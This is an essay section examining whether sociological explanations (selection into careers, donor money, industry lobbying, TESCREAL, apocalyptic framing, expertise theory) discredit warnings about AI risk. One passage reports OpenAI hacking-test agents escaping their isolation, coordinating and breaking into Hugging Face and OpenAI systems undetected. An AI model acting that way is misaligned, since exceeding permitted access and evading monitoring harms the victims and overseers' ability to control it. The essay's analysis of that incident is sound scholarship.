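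Ahmed and colleagues argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the very long-term future have merged into an "epistemic community". Political scientists use this term for a network of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem, values about why it matters, and a policy goal. Ahmed and colleagues emphasize that the community's recruiting and research reinforce each other. For example, a student might read a forum post about the dangers of AI, get career advice that recommends safety research, win an essay prize, and then publish a forecast that persuades the next student.

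This shows how the belief could spread and keep its supporters. But every scientific field recruits students and rewards good work, so much of the same description would fit molecular biology. Ahmed and colleagues looked at one community and did not measure anyone's beliefs before and after they joined, so they can't tell how many people the community persuaded and how many arrived already worried.

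The rewards don't always favour alarm, either. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, the field's largest donor, offered $225,000 in prizes for essays about AI risk. The two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets don't expect transformative AI soon and one attacking a well-known argument for catastrophe. Two essays are too few to show how the donor treats critics in general, but they are a reason not to assume that it pays only for agreement.

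How the community checks its claims matters at least as much as how it recruits. Navaie (2026) proposes stricter standards of evidence for the field in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. None of the ten alignment papers in Navaie's pilot study cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true rate of independent checking could be as high as 28%.

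Weak checking would let mistakes survive whether they make AI seem more dangerous or less. A paper that wrongly reports a dangerous behaviour would go unchallenged, and so would one that wrongly reports a successful safety technique. The pilot also included no papers on making AI more capable, so it doesn't show that safety researchers check each other less than other AI researchers do.

### Who enters the field and who leaves

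People choose where to work partly because of what they already believe. As a result, two professions can seem to have taught their members opposite views when neither has changed anyone's mind.

In an example with invented numbers, 200 of 1,000 computer science graduates are worried about AI. Of the worried graduates, 30% go into safety research and 10% into building models. Of the other 800, 2% go into safety research and 30% into building models.

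- Safety research gets 60 worried graduates and 16 unworried ones, so 79% of its recruits are worried.
- Model building gets 20 worried graduates and 240 unworried ones, so about 8% of its recruits are worried.
- If half of the worried model builders later resign over the danger, the share among those who remain falls to 4%.

In this example, safety research doesn't frighten people and a salary from a technology company doesn't reassure them, though a sociologist who surveyed the two professions could easily conclude otherwise. Agreement within each profession is also weak evidence about AI, just as agreement among the philosophers who accepted Nozick's argument was weak evidence.

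Audiences at events on AI risk are also self-selected. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people attending one at Harvard put the chance of catastrophe at 50.5% on average before it started. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an average of 16.2%. The two surveys used slightly different questions and were more than two years apart, but part of the gap is probably due to who chooses to attend such an event.

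Optimists also self-select into AI work. In a 2025 Pew survey that Portfolio cites, 56% of American AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. The experts may know more, but people who expect a technology to do harm are also less likely to spend their careers on it.

People who worry about AI risk make different career choices. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes how Coxon left Anthropic because he was worried, while Hubinger, who shares his worry, stayed. The nonprofit Palisade Research conducted 22 interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and had published 12 of them when SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported on them. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind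 puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and says he would leave if he didn't believe his work reduced the risk. Jeffrey Ladish left Anthropic because he thought AI development needed real government oversight.

Some former insiders are sceptical. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable to avoid "the nature of religious arguments". So working on safety at a leading company doesn't always lead people to believe that AI is dangerous, and those who leave do so for different reasons.

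Palisade's interviews can't show which kind of career is typical. Palisade recruited people through its own contacts, and it acknowledges that safety staff are overrepresented and that most who agreed to take part had something to say. A useful study would follow the same people from university through several jobs, including those who quit, and record their estimates of AI risk each year.

### Causes that people assert without measuring

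Critics of both sides most often attribute these beliefs to money, friends and stories, the causes with the least direct evidence. Ahmed and colleagues document donors and social networks around AI safety, but not how much these changed anyone's beliefs. None of the studies above compared people who had seen many films about killer robots with people who had seen few. Critics of the doubters likewise point to salaries and company funding without showing that the doubters would otherwise be worried.

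Direct payment from AI safety donors is unlikely to explain most of the concern about AI among the 1,580 researchers in AI Impacts' survey. They came from the whole of machine learning, and the safety field was small in 2024, so most of them probably never had a grant from such a donor. The donors may still have influenced them indirectly, through articles and lectures.

None of these studies isolates the effect of funding on belief. To do so, researchers could ask everyone who applies for an AI safety grant to estimate the risk before the decision and again two years later. They could then compare applicants who narrowly won with those who narrowly missed out, since the two groups should have started out much alike. They could do the same with people who narrowly got, or narrowly missed, a job building AI models.

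## Do the interests and culture of those who warn about AI discredit the warnings?

The interests and culture of people who warn about AI are reasons to give their word less weight, but they don't discredit the warnings. Some of the accusations against these people conflict with what they have done, and most of the rest could be true whether or not AI is dangerous.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies, published *Why AI Will Save the World*. He borrowed an idea from the economist Bruce Yandle, who had noticed that Baptists and bootleggers both gained when American towns banned Sunday sales of alcohol. The Baptists thought drinking was wrong, and the bootleggers had no legal competitors that day. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear that AI will destroy humanity, and the bootleggers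 are chief executives who want regulations that keep out start-ups and free software. He added that anyone paid to spread alarm is probably a bootlegger too.

This comparison doesn't discredit the Baptists. Andreessen allowed that they might be sincere, and even right, while serving as cover for the bootleggers. To show they were wrong, he needed a separate argument, so he argued that machines aren't alive and have no motives. That is a claim about machines, much like Mueller's, and readers can judge it without knowing who profits.

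A "bootlegger", meaning a company that backs regulation for its own profit, should support rules that cost smaller rivals more than they cost it. David Sacks accused Anthropic of doing this in October 2025, complaining that state laws were damaging start-ups. But California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed the month before, places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Nearly all start-ups fall below that threshold, so this law is poor evidence for the accusation.

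The charge is more plausible for open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. In July 2026 hundreds of companies signed a letter supporting a permissive policy towards these models, and Anthropic declined to sign. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* attributes this to a desire to control the technology. Amodei says he doesn't want to ban open-weight models as a category. But Anthropic does want mandatory safety tests and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, in which developers train a new model on the output of an existing one. Both measures could hurt competitors who give their models away.

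However, OpenAI and Google signed the letter, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind have warned about AI too. If the industry were issuing warnings to shut out free rivals, other firms should have joined Anthropic in refusing to sign. The accusation therefore applies to one firm at most. Even in Anthropic's case, someone who honestly feared that terrorists would use an open model to make a bioweapon would also want to test it first, so we can't tell the company's motive from its position.

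Some critics who fear AI have attacked Anthropic for asking for too little in its lobbying. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who thinks the danger is grave, objected to a draft federal bill that the company had circulated in Congress. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, he quotes Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, as saying that Congress should override state AI safety laws only if it passes a very strong national standard. Mowshowitz thought the draft fell well short of that. A single light standard would suit Anthropic's competitors as well as Anthropic, so this looks more like ordinary lobbying for manageable rules than an attempt to shut anyone out.

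### Does danger sell shares?

In autumn 2026, as the largest AI companies prepared to sell shares to the public, critics suggested that frightening stories about AI were part of the sales effort. A columnist in Mint argued that bad news attracts more attention than good news, and that people who hear how destructive AI can be come away impressed by its power. Bender made the same argument about advertising in 2023. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers’ Playbook* applied it to OpenAI: "The paranoia is the marketing".

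If this is right, talk of extinction should bring in money that the companies wouldn't otherwise have got. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) noted that funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings had caused the increase. They thought a simpler explanation was that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and made people worry. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but a reader can check this reasoning without trusting him. A better test, which none of these critics cites, would be to show investors the same prospectus with and without the warnings and ask what they would pay.

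The columnist in Mint also suggests that Facebook's $5 billion fine over the Cambridge Analytica scandal can be seen as an investment, because the scandal advertised how well Facebook could influence people. A political consultancy had misused Facebook users' data. Shareholders at first treated the scandal as bad news, and the company lost nearly $50 billion in market value in two days, though it recovered within months. If even a huge fine counts as advertising, the theory can explain any bad news, so bad news can't be evidence for it.

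Some of the companies' actions don't fit well with the theory that they warn people about AI only to sell their products. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that OpenAI decided not to release its latest model because of safety concerns. A company whose only motive was sales would normally go on to sell the model. Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, adds that the companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which would be odd if they wanted the publicity. This is weaker evidence than he suggests, since a company with a carefully planned message would also want its chief executive to deliver it instead of its engineers.

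### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks all these stories are "clearly false". He says that experts with no ties to the companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

The worry among outsiders does refute the claim that only people who profit from believing in AI risk believe in it. Most researchers in the survey he cites were academics, and 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. But he gives no comparable figures for company staff, so he hasn't shown that outsiders are "just as worried". Testing that would require asking the same question of company staff and of academics who do similar work at a similar level. Their answers from before they chose their jobs would also help, because people who aren't worried may be more willing to join the companies.

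One of his examples is Geoffrey Hinton, who he says wasn't affiliated with a major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before leaving in 2023 to speak more freely. Hinton is better evidence that people will give something up to issue a warning. So is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to promise not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

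Alexander's evidence about Amodei is stronger. Besides the 2013 conversation with Yudkowsky, he cites a 2017 podcast in which Amodei, then at OpenAI, said he hoped companies would cooperate on safety instead of racing. That year Amodei hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested building a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalls that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how they could raise more money.

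Amodei expressed his fear of AI in 2013, eight years before Anthropic was founded, so his financial interest in the company can't have caused it. That interest is a much more plausible explanation for his belief that Anthropic should help to build AI than for his belief that AI is dangerous. It could also make it harder for him to change his mind about the danger.

RealClearMarkets' *Anthropic's Altruism and Strategic Interest* (2026) asks in its headline whether the two are "Aligned Too Neatly". People often start businesses that suit what they already believe, so a close fit isn't suspicious by itself. The owner of a vegetarian restaurant gains when other people give up meat, but she probably gave it up before she opened the restaurant. Amodei could likewise be both sincere and self-interested, so showing that he is one doesn't show that he isn't the other.

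Events in the autumn suggest that warning about AI would be a dumb way to seek friendly regulation. The Federal Trade Commission investigated Anthropic and OpenAI, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, and at a Senate hearing one senator reportedly asked whether to make self-improving AI illegal. Nearly eight in ten Americans told pollsters that they wanted AI development to slow down or stop. But companies sometimes adopt plans that backfire, and a message that frightens voters might still attract investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November, according to Mint. The political trouble is therefore evidence against a plot to win favourable rules, but much weaker evidence against a plot to sell shares.

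None of the three replies weakens the explanation that beliefs about AI risk come from a subculture. Amodei's 2013 conversation even supports it, since he was talking to the people who are supposed to have formed that subculture.

### If they believed it, would they act like this?

Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* points out that most of the people warning about AI keep building it. Its author suspects they want the public to accept AI as inevitable and argue only about how to develop it, though he allows that they may truly believe it could kill everyone. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* finds a similar mismatch in one of Amodei's essays. Amodei thought very powerful AI might be one or two years away, yet recommended starting with laws that make companies disclose information, which would leave little time for stricter ones.

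Behaviour is a good test of sincerity, because people can easily say things they don't believe. But someone worried about AI may stay at an AI company because she expects others to build it anyway and believes she can make it safer, so staying doesn't distinguish her from a cynic. She may have reasoned badly, and her salary may have contributed to that. According to The National, Anthropic is fighting the White House in court over limits on how the Defence Department may use its models. This shows that the company will defend some principles even when doing so hurts it, though the dispute isn't about extinction.

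Even proof of insincerity would only cancel whatever weight we had given to the executives' word.

### The MisAnthropic statement

In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signers accuse the company of using "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) sets out the center's three charges against Anthropic. The first is Tegmark's complaint that the company warns the public about self-improving AI while boasting about it to investors. The second is that in February it dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. The third is an allegation that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

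Some signers think AI is extremely dangerous, while others don't, and a critic could find an interest for each of them.

| Signer | View of AI | Interest a critic could point to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nate Soares | Superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone | Runs a nonprofit that relies on donors who fear AI |
| Max Tegmark | Extinction is a serious danger | Chairs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on it |
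| Steven Pinker | Extinction scenarios rest on a confused idea of intelligence | Known for books arguing that life is getting better |
| Gary Marcus | Language models are unlikely to lead to superintelligence | Known as a critic of language models |
| Guillaume Verdon | AI should advance as fast as possible | Runs Extropic, a start-up that makes AI hardware |

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander disputes Pinker's doubts at length. In *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) argues that the wording was vague enough for almost anyone to sign, and that Verdon's real worry is that Anthropic will get rules imposed on everyone else. The signatures therefore show that people can distrust Anthropic's motives whatever they believe about the danger, not that the signers agree about AI risk. Soares could accept all three charges without lowering his estimate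 of the risk, and might reasonably raise it, because a reckless company is more likely to cause the disaster he fears.

The charge about investors also weakens the claim that Anthropic made up the danger. In its filing with the American financial regulator, the company described a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps to build the next. Companies can face penalties for misleading investors in such filings, so the statement is some evidence that Anthropic really expects AI to speed up AI research. Whether faster research would lead to a loss of control is a separate question.

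Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that several AI safety groups agreed with the statement privately but feared losing relationships or funding if they signed. If so, money is discouraging people in the field from criticizing Anthropic, which is different from paying them to exaggerate the danger. Hendrycks didn't name the groups, so the claim is hard to check. He has also advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, though for a token salary, so one can ask whether his own interests influence his claims.

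The Dossier goes further, accusing both Anthropic and its safety critics of wanting power over everyone else. Some of their proposals, such as international monitoring of AI chips, would give governments a lot of power, which is a good reason to examine the proposals closely. But someone who believed in a serious risk would accept stronger measures than someone who didn't, so the harshness of the proposals isn't evidence that the belief is a pretext.

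### TESCREAL

The best-known explanation by subculture comes from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (*First Monday*, 2024), they argued that a group of overlapping movements drives the race to build AGI. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, members of these movements hope to improve or replace human beings through technology, settle space, or do the most good for the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Gebru and Torres traced these hopes to early twentieth-century eugenics, and argued that the pursuit of AGI concentrates power and harms people who are already disadvantaged.

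There is good evidence for some of the social connections. DeepMind's founders met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference on the singularity that Yudkowsky's institute helped organize. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* traces the idea of self-improving machines from the mathematician I. J. Good in the 1960s to the circle around Yudkowsky, and says that such speculations "acquired the weight of prophecy" through repetition.

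The bundle is too broad to explain belief in AI risk, though. It includes both people who expect AGI to bring paradise and people who expect it to kill everyone, so their shared culture can't explain why they disagree. That culture better explains why they all believe that AGI is possible and would matter more than almost anything else. Yudkowsky stayed in the culture while going from wanting to speed up superintelligence to wanting it stopped.

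The link to eugenics doesn't show that anyone is wrong about AI. R. A. Fisher was an enthusiastic eugenicist, and researchers still use his statistical methods to test whether drugs work. The history could matter in another way, if it showed that people's ideas about whose lives count still affect which AI systems they build. This is Gebru and Torres's main concern.

They also make an argument that doesn't depend on history. Engineers test a product against a description of what it should do, and a machine meant to do everything has no such description. If that is correct, nobody can properly establish that an AGI is safe, which would be a reason to avoid building one. People who fear extinction could accept that reason.

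Other writers attack the subculture through its strangest ideas. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* says it is hard to forget that Yudkowsky and Soares's book comes from "the same community of nerds" that produced Roko's Basilisk. This is a thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the original post in 2010 and banned discussion of it on his forum for years, so it is an odd idea to hold against him. Judging how reliable a community is would require a fair sample of its claims, including the dull ones. The essay then argues that whether a machine is conscious and really wants things matters for prediction, and readers can assess that argument without knowing about the basilisk.

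### Apocalypse and worldview

In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), the religion scholar Robert Geraci compared predictions about AI in popular books by roboticists and futurists with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In both, he found writers who were dissatisfied with the present world and with their bodies, and who expected a new world in which people would have perfect bodies. In the modern version, people upload their minds into machines.

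Geraci described writers who looked forward to this future. Critics have since applied the comparison to people who dread it. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot calls the AI apocalypse "no different" from earlier ones and concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

Any warning that humanity might end will sound like an apocalypse, including a correct one, so the resemblance doesn't show that people who fear AI are thinking religiously. If astronomers discovered a large asteroid on course for the Earth, they too would predict destruction from the sky on a known date and urge everyone to act before it was too late. Better evidence of religious thinking would be features that the warning doesn't require, such as a promise that believers will be saved, or a predicted date that is pushed back whenever it passes, without new evidence.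 A critic could look for these features among people who fear AI, and also among those who expect it to cure death.

The resemblance is also looser than Thelot suggests. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which is sceptical about predictions of technological doom, notes that Christian millenarians expected Christ to turn society into a permanent utopia and did not expect technology to destroy it.

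Sigal Samuel offered a more balanced explanation in Vox in 2025. Her essay treats both sides as having worldviews, although its headline, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, is aimed at only one. The first worldview is Yudkowsky and Soares's. In the second, AI is a normal technology, like electricity, to which society will adapt. She compares them to the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit, because she found each persuasive in turn and could hardly consider both at once. She describes a worldview as a combination of assumptions, evidence, ways of interpreting evidence, and values, and says a faulty part can go unnoticed inside a convincing story.

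This helps to explain why people draw opposite lessons from the same event, but it doesn't count against either side. Nor does a reader have to choose one. Soares puts the chance of catastrophe above 95%. Suppose the chance is 95% if his worldview is right and 0.1% if the normal-technology view is right, and that a reader gives his view only a 10% chance of being right:

0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 0.1% ≈ 9.6%

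Almost all of this comes from the worldview she thinks is probably wrong. To get below 1%, she would have to give that worldview less than a 1% chance of being right. A critic who has shown only that it is a worldview hasn't given her a reason to be that confident it is wrong.

### The poor record of doomsday predictions

People have predicted many catastrophes that never came. Palladium lists fears about nuclear war, pollution and exhausted resources, overpopulation and global warming, and notes that civilization is still here. This is a base-rate argument, which is about how often claims of a certain kind turn out to be true, while a genetic argument is about why somebody believes a claim. The base rate is legitimate evidence, and it would apply equally to a warning from someone who belongs to no subculture and has nothing to sell.

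The argument is stronger when the list of failed predictions is longer. Suppose someone starts with no idea what share of such claims are true. Under a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after *n* similar claims have all proved false, she should give the next one a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of being true. With Palladium's four examples, that is 1 in 6, or about 17%, which most people would still call a serious chance. With a hundred failed predictions, it is about 1%.

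But not everything on the list has failed. The climate is still warming, and people who feared nuclear war mostly said what would happen if one broke out. The prediction in Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s is a clearer failure.

Our record of extinction predictions also could not contain any correct ones, however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be left to look back on them. This matters less for smaller disasters, which leave survivors.

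*Formalizing the “AI x-risk is unlikely because it is ridiculous” argument*, a forum post whose author still takes the risk seriously, adds an argument about science fiction: we hear some ideas because they are sound and others because they make good stories, so among the ideas we hear, those that make good stories are less often sound than the rest.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 ideas are sound, and that half of the sound ideas and half of the unsound ones make good stories. If people hear about every sound idea and every good story, they hear about 550 ideas, of which 18% are sound. Of the 500 that make good stories, 50 are sound, which is 10%, the same share as among all 1,000. So if an idea makes a good story, as robot rebellion does in films, the fact that it is widely known doesn't make it more likely to be sound than an idea picked at random, but it doesn't make it less likely either.

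Several people who replied to the post thought such rules of thumb were useful for deciding whether to look into a subject, but should mostly give way to the technical arguments after that. Palladium likewise says each prediction needs its own assessment. If someone starts with a 1% chance that a danger is real because of a hundred false alarms, then to reach 10% she would need evidence about 11 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. She can't find out whether such evidence exists by counting the false alarms again.

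Reassurances have also been wrong. Manufacturers told the public that leaded petrol and asbestos were safe, and both killed large numbers of people. A reader who counts failed warnings ought to count failed reassurances too.

### The doubters' money

The AI industry's largest political campaign has opposed the kind of regulation that people worried about AI want. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, spends to defeat candidates who have tried to regulate AI. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Greg Brockman gave it $25 million. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, helped set up the fund, and he and Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs took part in early conversations about the need to shape industry-friendly policies. OpenAI says that Brockman acted in a personal capacity and that the company neither funds nor directs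 the group.

This makes Andreessen's theory about bootleggers harder to apply to the industry as a whole. If AI companies generally wanted regulation to protect them from competition, the people who run and finance them would be unlikely to spend so much to prevent it. But Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation, so the theory could still be true of Anthropic.

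A sister organization of the fund, Build American AI, offered social media influencers deals such as $5,000 for a video describing China's progress in AI as a threat. The journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs an industry watchdog group, also connected it to two accounts on X. One mocked "doomers", and the other posed as a doomer and posted violent messages. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, some of what looked like evidence about the culture of people who fear AI came from their opponents. Obsolete's author has a book on the subject to sell, but readers can check most of these claims against reports in other publications.

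The spending is evidence about what the donors want from politicians, but it doesn't show that AI is dangerous or that the donors secretly believe it is.

Yann LeCun has a different kind of interest. He runs a company that is trying to develop AI in a new way, so he gains if people think language models are a dead end, and also if governments leave AI alone. Alexander's test for Amodei was whether the belief came before the interest. LeCun set out his alternative to language models in 2022, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, so his present company can't have caused his opinion of them. The opinion was also inconvenient for Meta, which went on to spend heavily on such models. His lack of fear is harder to assess this way, because he was already working for Facebook when the public argument about superintelligence became prominent in 2014.

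He passes part of the test, then, and Amodei passes it more clearly, though passing it doesn't make either of them right about AI.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Some evidence doesn't depend on the motives of people on either side. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of a large group of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they found a way to communicate and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tools. OpenAI didn't notice until Hugging Face told it, as Singal recounts.

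On 26 August OpenAI published a report on the attack, and so did METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the risks of AI. A headline quoted in Mint put the number of agents involved at 700. According to Singal, the agents coordinated in ways OpenAI had never anticipated and also broke into OpenAI's own systems.

People at METR and Redwood tend to take AI risk seriously, and they had to rely on OpenAI for the agents' internal records. But Hugging Face disclosed the break-in before OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers, so people can accept that the break-in happened without trusting the AI safety community or OpenAI. The order of events also counts against the idea that the story was promotional, because a company staging a display of its product's power would be unlikely to leave the victim to discover it.

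The reports support the claim that AI agents can act outside the limits their developers set, work together to do so, and go unnoticed for days. Anyone who assumed that a leading company would quickly spot such behaviour now has a reason to reconsider.

The reports provide much less support for the claim that AI might cause extinction. OpenAI had set these agents to work on hacking, so it is less surprising that they hacked something than if they had been answering customers' questions. They ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI moved to contain them once it knew what they had done. To cause a catastrophe, AI systems would also have to keep running after people tried to stop them, and have the means and some reason to do harm on an enormous scale. The attack on Hugging Face didn't test any of that. We also can't infer from a single incident how often agents behave this way without knowing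 how many similar tests ended without trouble.

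## Does the sociology of expertise tell us whom to trust on AI risk?

Sociologists of expertise can help us decide whom to trust about what AI systems do today and how companies handle them, but they can't help in the same way with the chance of extinction, because nobody has experience of anything like it.

The best-known scheme for choosing experts comes from *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, by the Cardiff University sociologists Collins and Evans (2002). They started from the problem that governments often have to act before scientists agree.

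Collins and Evans divide the sociology of science into waves, in a history they deliberately simplify. In the first wave, during the 1950s and 1960s, sociologists mostly took scientists' authority for granted and tried to explain why science worked so well. People expected a trained scientist to speak with authority on his own subject and often on others. In the second wave, from the early 1970s, sociologists such as Bloor showed that experiments and theories alone don't settle disputes, and that scientists' authority is partly a social product. This was a good reason to let more people into technical decisions, but it gave officials no way to decide where to stop, or to explain why they should ask a physicist rather than a novelist about a reactor.

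Collins and Evans proposed a third wave, in which sociologists accept these findings but also say who the experts are. They count only people with long experience of the particular matter as experts, regardless of formal qualifications. On this view, a chemist who has never worked on vaccines is a layperson on that subject.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Collins and Evans take their main example from Cumbria in north-west England, where radioactive rain fell on the hills after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The sociologist Brian Wynne found that local sheep farmers knew a great deal about their animals and about how rainwater moved across the hills. They had also farmed near the nuclear site at Sellafield for decades. Government scientists were reluctant to take their advice. Other writers called the farmers' knowledge "lay expertise", but Collins and Evans objected that the farmers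 were a small group of specialists who had no formal qualifications.

The farmers also had a stake in the outcome, since they owned the sheep. To separate this stake from expertise, Collins and Evans imagined that London financiers had bought the farms just before the accident and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would then have had the owners' right to a say, while the farmers would still have had the knowledge.

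The farmers had contributory expertise, which is the ability to do the work of a field. Interactional expertise is the ability to talk competently about that work without being able to do it. Sociologists who study scientists need it, and Collins and Evans admit that some have failed to acquire it in fields they wanted to study. The core set is the small group of scientists, perhaps a dozen, whose experiments or theories bear directly on a disputed question.

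Collins tested interactional expertise on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for more than thirty years but had never done their physics. In 2006 he and one of the physicists each answered seven technical questions, and nine researchers in the field tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven couldn't decide, and two picked Collins. This was a small test of one unusually experienced sociologist, but it supports the idea that people can learn to talk like practitioners by spending years among them. If specialists couldn't tell from the answers who did the work, television viewers probably can't tell from a fluent interview.

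### Does ranking experts break the symmetry principle?

Collins had become known for explaining scientific disputes without saying who was right, so ranking experts looks like a retreat from that approach. He says in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that the 2002 paper changed the emphasis of his work.

He and Evans argue that the two projects answer different questions. A sociologist who asks how scientists came to agree has to leave aside whether they were right, or her explanation will be circular, whereas an official has to decide whom to consult tomorrow. He and Evans rank speakers by their experience rather than ranking claims by their truth, and they expect members of a core set to disagree, as Millikan and Ehrenhaft did about the charge of the electron.

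Collins and Evans also use Shapin's study of phrenology, which showed that Edinburgh politics influenced what people concluded about the brain. This doesn't mean scientists should have asked Edinburgh's politicians for advice about brains, just as finding bias in the courts is no reason to add more.

This defence works for choosing among people within a field, but it is weaker for choosing between fields. Collins and Evans don't want a government to consult an astrologer on technical questions, even one with forty years of experience. But they admit that they have "almost nothing to say" about how to decide which fields count, and they fall back on what members of Western scientific society accept. This is a serious gap for AI. A few people have been thinking about superintelligence for more than twenty years. Their admirers would compare them to radiation scientists and their critics to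 astrologers, and Collins and Evans's scheme gives no way to decide which comparison is better.

### Who chose the question?

Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, replied that the scheme takes for granted who framed the question. So did Wynne, whose study of the farmers Collins and Evans had reinterpreted. In Cumbria, for instance, somebody had to decide that the issue was how to keep radioactive meat off the market rather than whether people should have to live beside Sellafield. The choice of question affects who looks like an expert. Rip (2003), in *Constructing Expertise*, criticized using core sets as the starting point.

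The objection matters for AI too. Prospect argues that the real answer to warnings like Coxon's is about how people frame the issue, not about the probabilities. Journalists will call AI researchers if the question is how likely AI is to kill everyone, but lawyers, workers and voters have as much to contribute if the question is whether a few companies should decide how fast to build AI.

Collins and Evans acknowledged in 2002 that specialists may be working on different questions from the ones that concern the public, and they gave citizens a political say that doesn't depend on expertise. In *STS as Science or Politics* (2017), Collins, Evans and Weinel quoted Jasanoff's later complaint that a narrow focus on citizens' competence "misses the politics that frames the debate", and answered that their approach had always continued the earlier work on framing. Officials who ask who chose a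 question may still need someone who can answer it.

### Did symmetry help post-truth politics?

Most of the 2017 exchange was about populism. Oxford Dictionaries had made "post-truth" its word of the year for 2016, after the British vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's first election. Steve Fuller, a social theorist, claimed that post-truth had grown out of STS. Sergio Sismondo replied in an editorial in *Social Studies of Science* that STS wasn't to blame. He argued that scholars who say a scientific result could have been otherwise rarely mean that it could *easily* have been otherwise. Getting people to accept a different result would have taken other equipment, effort and ways of checking.

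Collins and colleagues thought Sismondo was rewriting history. They wrote that the logic of symmetry "invites exactly the scepticism about experts" that populists were exploiting, whether or not it had influenced any of them. They also denied that post-truth politics is easy, since propaganda takes a lot of work. They asked why STS scholars are horrified when tobacco companies pay scientists to keep a controversy going. If science were just another form of politics, this would be ordinary lobbying, so the scholars must already believe that real expertise exists.

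In *STS, symmetry and post-truth*, Lynch (2017) defended the symmetry principle as Bloor had stated it, pointing out that it doesn't stop sociologists from believing that one side is right. He thought it was "the height of hubris" to suggest that climate sceptics and others had got their methods from STS, and asked whether any chain of causes connected the two.

Lynch is right about what the symmetry principle permits, and Collins and colleagues don't supply the chain of causes he asked for. But they are right that a sociologist who has only that principle can't advise an official who must choose between experts this week.

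### Spotting a counterfeit controversy

Martin Weinel's *Counterfeit Scientific Controversies in Science Policy Contexts* (2008) had already addressed the narrower problem of how officials can tell a real scientific dispute from a manufactured one. Weinel imagines waking up one morning convinced that kiwi fruit causes lung cancer, perhaps because people inhale fibres from the skin. In his example, newspapers report the claim, kiwi eaters with cancer come forward, and campaigners demand a ban while cancer researchers protest.

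Weinel's four criteria for deciding whether officials should take such a dispute seriously amount to these questions:

1. Does the claim fit with existing science as far as possible? A claim can be revolutionary, but the people making it should try to keep whatever they don't need to change.
2. Does the person who started the dispute have relevant expertise, gained among specialists or through long practice?
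3. Has anyone done suitable work to support the claim, such as experiments, theory or systematic observation?
4. Are specialists still arguing about it, or have they already settled it or decided that it wasn't worth discussing?

The kiwi scare fails on every count, so a government could ignore it without paying for an inquiry.

Weinel had also interviewed people in South Africa about a real case. In October 1999 President Thabo Mbeki told the upper house of parliament that a large volume of scientific literature described the drug AZT as a danger to health. Doctors elsewhere were using AZT to reduce the risk of mothers passing HIV to their babies. Mbeki had found the literature on the internet, and someone reading alone can't easily tell which papers specialists still take seriously. Specialists already knew about the drug's side effects and had judged that a short course did much more good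 than harm.

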